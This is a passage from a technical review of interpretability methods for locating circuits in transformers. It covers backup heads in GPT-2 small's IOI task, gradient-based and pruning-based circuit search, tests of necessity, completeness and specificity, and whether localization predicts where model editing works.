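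The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Across 30 runs on IOI with 1,000 connections per circuit, the combined version reduced the average number of differences between two circuits by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. However, the circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better.

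Denoising can miss some backup heads because it inserts the output a head had in the clean run, when the primary heads were working. If the head wrote nothing useful in that run, there is nothing to restore. Noising and denoising can therefore both give a score near zero to a cold spare, which changes its output only after the primary heads fail. Denoising finds hot spares more easily because their clean outputs already carry the answer. Conditional co-ablation can detect both kinds, as long as the head's effect grows after the primary heads are removed.

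### Gradients corrected for cancellation

Even a single pass through every component is expensive if the components are neurons at particular positions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, note that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion of these on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They start from attribution patching, which approximates the effect of noising a component as

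effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The gradient comes from the clean run and shows how the performance measure responds to small changes in the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give estimates for every component on a pair of prompts.

Gradient-based estimates can miss important components when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, because small changes to its attention scores then have almost no effect, although a large change would. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them.

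Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 2.00 and the indirect effect is −1.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.005, one-twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct for this cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. On a single pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, GradDrop found several neurons with large effects that the original method had missed. The benefit was smaller when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to vary between prompts.

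Self-repair can produce the same kind of cancellation. Suppose a primary head in a 12-layer model adds 2.0 to the margin, and one later layer responds by subtracting 1.8. The estimate is 2.0 with the responding layer blocked, 0 with the head's own layer blocked, and 0.2 with any of the other ten blocked. These estimates sum to 4.0, so the final score is 4.0 / 11 = 0.36, which is higher than the true total effect of 0.2 but far below the head's direct contribution of 2.0.

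GradDrop can make a compensated primary head easier to find, but it was designed to estimate the effects of single components in the intact model, and a completely dormant backup has no such effect. Kramár and colleagues also recommend checking the highest-scoring components by patching them one at a time, which would again make a compensated head look unimportant.

Gradients become much more useful for finding backups when a researcher compares them before and after removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues report these AUCs for the documented backups:

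| Measurement | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. With that comparison, GradDrop nearly matches conditional co-ablation and needs about 24 backward passes in GPT-2 small instead of 283 ablation runs. This could make it more practical for very large models. But it requires a chosen answer for its gradient, and it can miss backups that mostly affect other parts of the output. In an artificial test, the AUC of a simpler gradient score fell from 0.95 to 0.59 as the backups' effects moved away from the answer, while conditional co-ablation's AUC stayed at 0.90.

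Kramár and colleagues also offer a check for missed components. They patch random subsets of components, including each with probability p, and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. The calculation assumes that effects are roughly additive. For two interchangeable components, the expected estimate is p, because patching one matters only when the other is also patched. For three, it is p². A small p therefore makes redundant components look unimportant, while a large p disrupts so much of the model that the result may be poor evidence about normal behaviour.

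### Learning which parts to keep

Learned pruning evaluates components together. Edge Pruning gives each connection an adjustable number that determines whether it stays, then trains all the numbers at once to keep the output close to the full model's while using few connections. Because many connections are missing at the same time during training, the method can detect that at least one of two substitutes has to stay.

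When two heads are interchangeable, Edge Pruning and other searches for small, faithful circuits can drop one, because keeping both makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer with two such heads. Edge Pruning kept only one, and the initial values determined which. ACDC also kept only one, depending on the order in which it tested them.

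Running the search from several starting points can reveal some of the discarded parts. If one connection appears in some of the resulting circuits and a second appears only when the first is missing, they may be substitutes. The researcher still has to remove both together to check, since unimportant connections can also appear in some circuits and not others by chance.

Another option is to train for completeness by choosing a small set of components whose removal damages the behaviour as much as possible. This favours keeping all the substitutes, but if a behaviour needs two parts, removing either one is enough to break it, so the search can leave the other out. Chen and colleagues' combined approach is meant to keep both substitutes and parts that are needed together.

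### Choosing a search method

The costs below are for the attention heads of GPT-2 small:

| Method | Needed beforehand | Cost | Redundancy it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate all groups of up to three heads | A performance measure | About 498,000 ablation runs | Four or more interchangeable heads |
| Noise and denoise each head | Matched clean and corrupted prompts | 288 patched runs | Backups with no useful output until the primary heads fail |
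| GradDrop in the intact model | A performance measure and replacement values | About 12 backward passes | Dormant backups |
| Learned pruning for faithfulness | A target size and replacement values | A full training run | All but one of a group of substitutes |
| Conditional co-ablation | The primary heads | 283 ablation runs | Backups that cover for each other, and suppressors that relax |

Conditional co-ablation misses backups that can replace each other because it still tests candidates one at a time. If either of two backups can fully replace the primary heads, both score zero. The IOI backups are easier to find because each restores only part of what the primary heads contributed.

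The main practical limit of conditional co-ablation is that it needs a primary set. For heads that write the answer directly, a researcher can often find this set without removing anything. Gong and colleagues recovered exactly the three Name Movers by looking for heads that attend to the right name, can copy it, and make the largest direct contributions in the intact model. This doesn't work for earlier heads that only pass information to later ones. Gong and colleagues identified the induction heads in other models by their characteristic attention patterns instead.

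In IOI, adding unrelated heads to the primary set did more harm than leaving out real ones. Supplying only one of the three Name Movers left the AUC at 0.94. Supplying all three with one unrelated head lowered it slightly to 0.92, and with four unrelated heads it fell to 0.74. At least on this task, a short list of heads with well-supported roles is a better starting point than a long list of possible ones.

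## How should a localization claim be tested and worded?

Each kind of localization claim needs a different experiment:

| Claim about a set of components | Test |
|---|---|
| The behaviour needs the set | Ablate the whole set together and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size in the same layers |
| The set is enough | Ablate everything else |
| The set includes everything the model uses | Ablate parts of it, both in the isolated circuit and in the full model, and compare |
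| Nothing else can produce the behaviour | Remove the set, then search the rest of the model for an alternative |
| The set is specific to one task | Ablate it on other tasks |

### Necessity and sufficiency

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are necessary as a group, because without them the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The three Name Mover heads alone are not necessary.

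*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones, built from random paths between the model's input and output. To pass, a circuit had to beat at least 90% of them. The IOI circuit passed the necessity test, because removing it changed the model's scores more than removing random circuits of the same size. It also passed the sufficiency test, because it matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did.

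The circuit failed two stricter tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often:

|P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < 0.1

The independence test requires that, once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores have no statistical relationship to the full model's.

These failures are less serious than they sound. A circuit whose margin is 0.1 below the model's on every prompt is very accurate, but it fails the equivalence test because it never outscores the model, while a circuit whose margin is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The heads outside the circuit could also fail the independence test by consistently favouring the wrong name, which would not mean that they can do the task.

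Passing these two tests is also weak evidence. The null hypothesis in both is that the circuit is good, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. Two circuits built into artificial models passed both tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, none passed the equivalence test and only one, for induction, passed the independence test.

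### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness criterion to catch missing substitutes. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is empty, this is the ordinary test of faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the test compares a model with every head ablated to one with only the circuit ablated. In GPT-2 small, that difference is about 1.07 logits based on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, although they used a different replacement value from Wang's.

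In Wang's example of a model with two identical circuits, suppose either one gives a margin of 4 and the researcher has found only one of them, K. Removing K leaves the researcher's account with a margin of 0, but the full model still has a margin of 4 from the other circuit, so the incompleteness score is 4.

The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and found only small differences. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The largest difference was 3.09 logits, or 87% of the intact margin. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what they had in common.

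A smaller circuit, without the backups and the Negative Name Movers, had a margin within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit looks better. Knocking out random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model kept working after knockouts that broke the smaller circuit. The step-by-step search found similarly large differences between each circuit and the full model.

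A circuit can also include parts that the behaviour doesn't need. Wang and colleagues counted a head as needed if removing it had an effect after some other set of heads had already been removed. Every head met this criterion, though removing some of them changed the margin by little more than 1% of its original value. Shi and colleagues instead removed connections one at a time from the otherwise intact circuit and found that about 20% could each be removed with little effect.

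Redundancy could explain part of this disagreement. If two backups can replace each other, removing either one matters once the other is gone, so both pass Wang's test. Removing a connection to only one of them may change nothing, so the connection would be judged unnecessary under Shi's test. Before dropping such a connection from a circuit, a researcher should test it again with its possible substitutes removed.

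### Searching for another circuit

A claim that only certain heads can perform a behaviour is hard to support, because a search that finds no alternative may have missed one. For the Name Movers, the search is easy, and it refutes the claim because removing them reveals the backups. Conditional co-ablation automates this kind of search for single heads.

Whether the whole circuit has an alternative depends on what counts as one. The other 118 heads do not perform IOI when the circuit is removed, but some of their connections might if their other connections were removed too.

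Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a mask to select connections that could perform IOI with all others set to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first mask's connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and with either set alone the model scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The sets shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. The researchers also found a working set of three connections, and could find other working sets after excluding any one of the three.

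Chen, Jin and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their argument that these alternatives coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that appear after an ablation. Removing the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. If both sets independently produced the answer in the intact model, the second should have a good chance of still producing it after the first is removed.

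The shared connections may be essential, or other connections may interfere. Training the mask may also have assembled a computation that the intact model doesn't use, since the search can choose from about 32,500 connections and its objective also rewards sets whose removal breaks the task. The result shows that a sufficient circuit need not be unique, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally runs several copies.

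In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits.

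These counts probably include many near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another circuit that works. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more functions at once, up to four. They caution that their networks differ drastically from language models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes this kind of non-uniqueness from compensation after an ablation. Two different circuits can each reproduce a behaviour even if no component changes its function when another is ablated. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in pretrained language models and also found that more than one group can be sufficient. In one of its studies, zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

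### The closure test

Researchers sometimes propose a circuit because its heads tend to be active on the same inputs. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether such groups matter to the model's behaviour. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded whether each head's attention was more concentrated than usual, then grouped heads whose patterns depended on one another.

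The closure test zeroes the whole group and compares the result with zeroing five random groups of the same size. A group passes if zeroing it raises the model's loss (its prediction error), lowers accuracy and lowers the correct token's logit, and at least one of these effects is clearly outside the range for the random groups.

Xu tested two dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, which sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. In OLMoE, ordinary clustering found nothing on natural text. Xu then grouped the examples by which experts they used and found a cluster of 22 heads in one group. The structure in that group matched known head types better than the structure in any of ten random divisions of the examples, so it probably did not arise by chance.

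| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change, random heads | Change in right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, the cluster's own examples | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
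| OLMoE, other examples | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

All four groups in the dense models passed, though Xu calls the 25-head group a weak pass. The OLMoE cluster failed because removing it improved the model's predictions, and improved them more on other examples than on the ones where Xu had found the cluster. Heads can evidently form a real statistical cluster without supporting the model's predictions.

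Xu says that none of the three measures showed damage on the cluster's own examples, but the right token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under the test's own criteria. The failure therefore depends on the loss, which is the better guide here because lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change the output. Xu interprets the large logit drop and tiny rise in loss in Pythia as a sign of redundancy in later layers. But a general fall in the logits would produce the same pattern, and the loss and logit figures together imply a general fall of about 2.95. The difference between the right token's logit and those of its competitors would be more informative.

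The passes are limited evidence too, because with only five random groups for comparison, an ordinary group would do the most damage one time in six by chance. OLMo also got only 1% of the artificial sequences right before any heads were removed, so its result on them is little evidence of how it performs the task.

Attention patterns alone can also mislead. In an early version of Pythia, zeroing heads that attended sharply to the previous token did not harm predictions. In an early version of OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token already mattered.

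### Does the circuit belong to one task?

A circuit can beat random controls and still say little about a particular task, because some components are needed for almost everything. Li and Subramani measured this with a specificity gap. For task A, it is the accuracy lost after ablating A's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost on A after ablating the circuits for other tasks. They found the circuits with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and averaged over six tasks and five models:

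| Parts of the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were barely specific, while circuits of neurons were much more specific but varied from one prompt to the next. Typically, 89% of a prompt's circuit of heads and layers found with EAP-IG also belonged to the task's common circuit, but only 4% of its neuron circuit did. The neuron circuit for IOI was an exception to this specificity, since ablating it left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

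In one comparison, the circuits found depended more on the discovery method than on the task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

These results are weaker evidence about attention heads than about MLP layers, because more than 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models were MLP layers. In one exception, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that ablating selected heads can remove a capability in a targeted way.

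The opposite problem is a claim that covers too many prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task worked on other versions in fewer than half of the pairs tested. So a circuit found with one sentence template may not explain the whole task.

### What a null result permits

A study of chest X-rays shows how easily a failed ablation can lead to a claim of redundancy. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a transformer that divides an image into patches and treats them much like tokens. In 123 of 200 images, one head, L8H10, attended mainly to the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text. Digitally replacing the text with surrounding tissue usually reduced this attention, which is good evidence that the head responds to the text.

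They then zeroed L8H10 in a version of the model trained to diagnose X-rays, and later zeroed two more heads as well:

| Heads zeroed | Diagnoses changed, corner-attending images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the text signal. That is possible, but the result has several other explanations:

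- **The classifier may not use the text.** The text-replacement experiments measured attention, not diagnoses, so they don't show that the text affects the output.
- **The added heads may be the wrong ones.** The researchers chose them for their concentrated attention, and did not show that they read the text.
- **The head may work differently in the classifier.** They identified L8H10 in a general image model but ablated it in classifiers that other people had trained further.
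- **The test may be too small.** For the three-head ablation, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points fewer changes on the corner-attending images to 7 points more.

The rise in changed diagnoses from 5% to 10% doesn't show redundancy either. The two added heads might have caused the extra changes on their own, and no random three-head sets were tested for comparison.

Researchers should first replace the text and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, there is no effect for backup heads to preserve. If it does, they could look for other heads that respond to the text and ablate them together with L8H10. If the heads are redundant, we would expect this to reduce the text's influence on the diagnosis by more than the sum of the reductions from ablating each head separately.

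### Does location predict where editing works?

Researchers often support a localization claim by changing the model at the proposed location and showing that its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this logic in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by disrupting the prompt and restoring activations, then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the fact.

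The strength of the location signal barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location signal raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between signal and success was slightly negative (−0.13). The signal may have predicted so little partly because edits succeeded nearly everywhere, with average scores above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

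An edit can succeed without touching the original mechanism if it adds a strong enough signal for the new answer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an example when editing attention heads to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. A standard editing method worked much better on 16 heads chosen for their link to truthfulness than on 16 random heads. But when they optimized the edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that worked as well as adjusting the whole model.

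Location may matter more for erasing information than for overriding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in chosen weights. They then scored how well removal methods targeted those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main test, on email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method suppressed the answers well but scored only 0.515. A simple method given the true location scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses returned after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted recovery as well as the simple method did.

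A correct localization claim can also become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits shift during later training, and that this affects attention-based skills more than knowledge held in MLP layers.

### Rewriting three claims

A well-worded claim names the model, the prompts, the intervention and the measured effect:

| Overstated claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
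| The Name Mover Heads are where GPT-2 small solves IOI. | On IOI prompts, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 make the largest positive direct contributions to GPT-2 small's margin. Ablating all three lowers the margin by only about 5% to 11%, because the rest of the network compensates. |
| The 26-head circuit is the mechanism for IOI. | With the MLP layers running and averages in place of the other heads' outputs, these 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's margin. Some knockouts affect the circuit and the full model very differently, and other sets of connections can also perform the task. |
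| The X-ray classifier stores the text signal redundantly across many heads. | Zeroing L8H10, alone or with two other heads, did not change diagnoses detectably more often on images where L8H10 attends to the corner. Other heads may carry the signal, or the classifier may not use it. |
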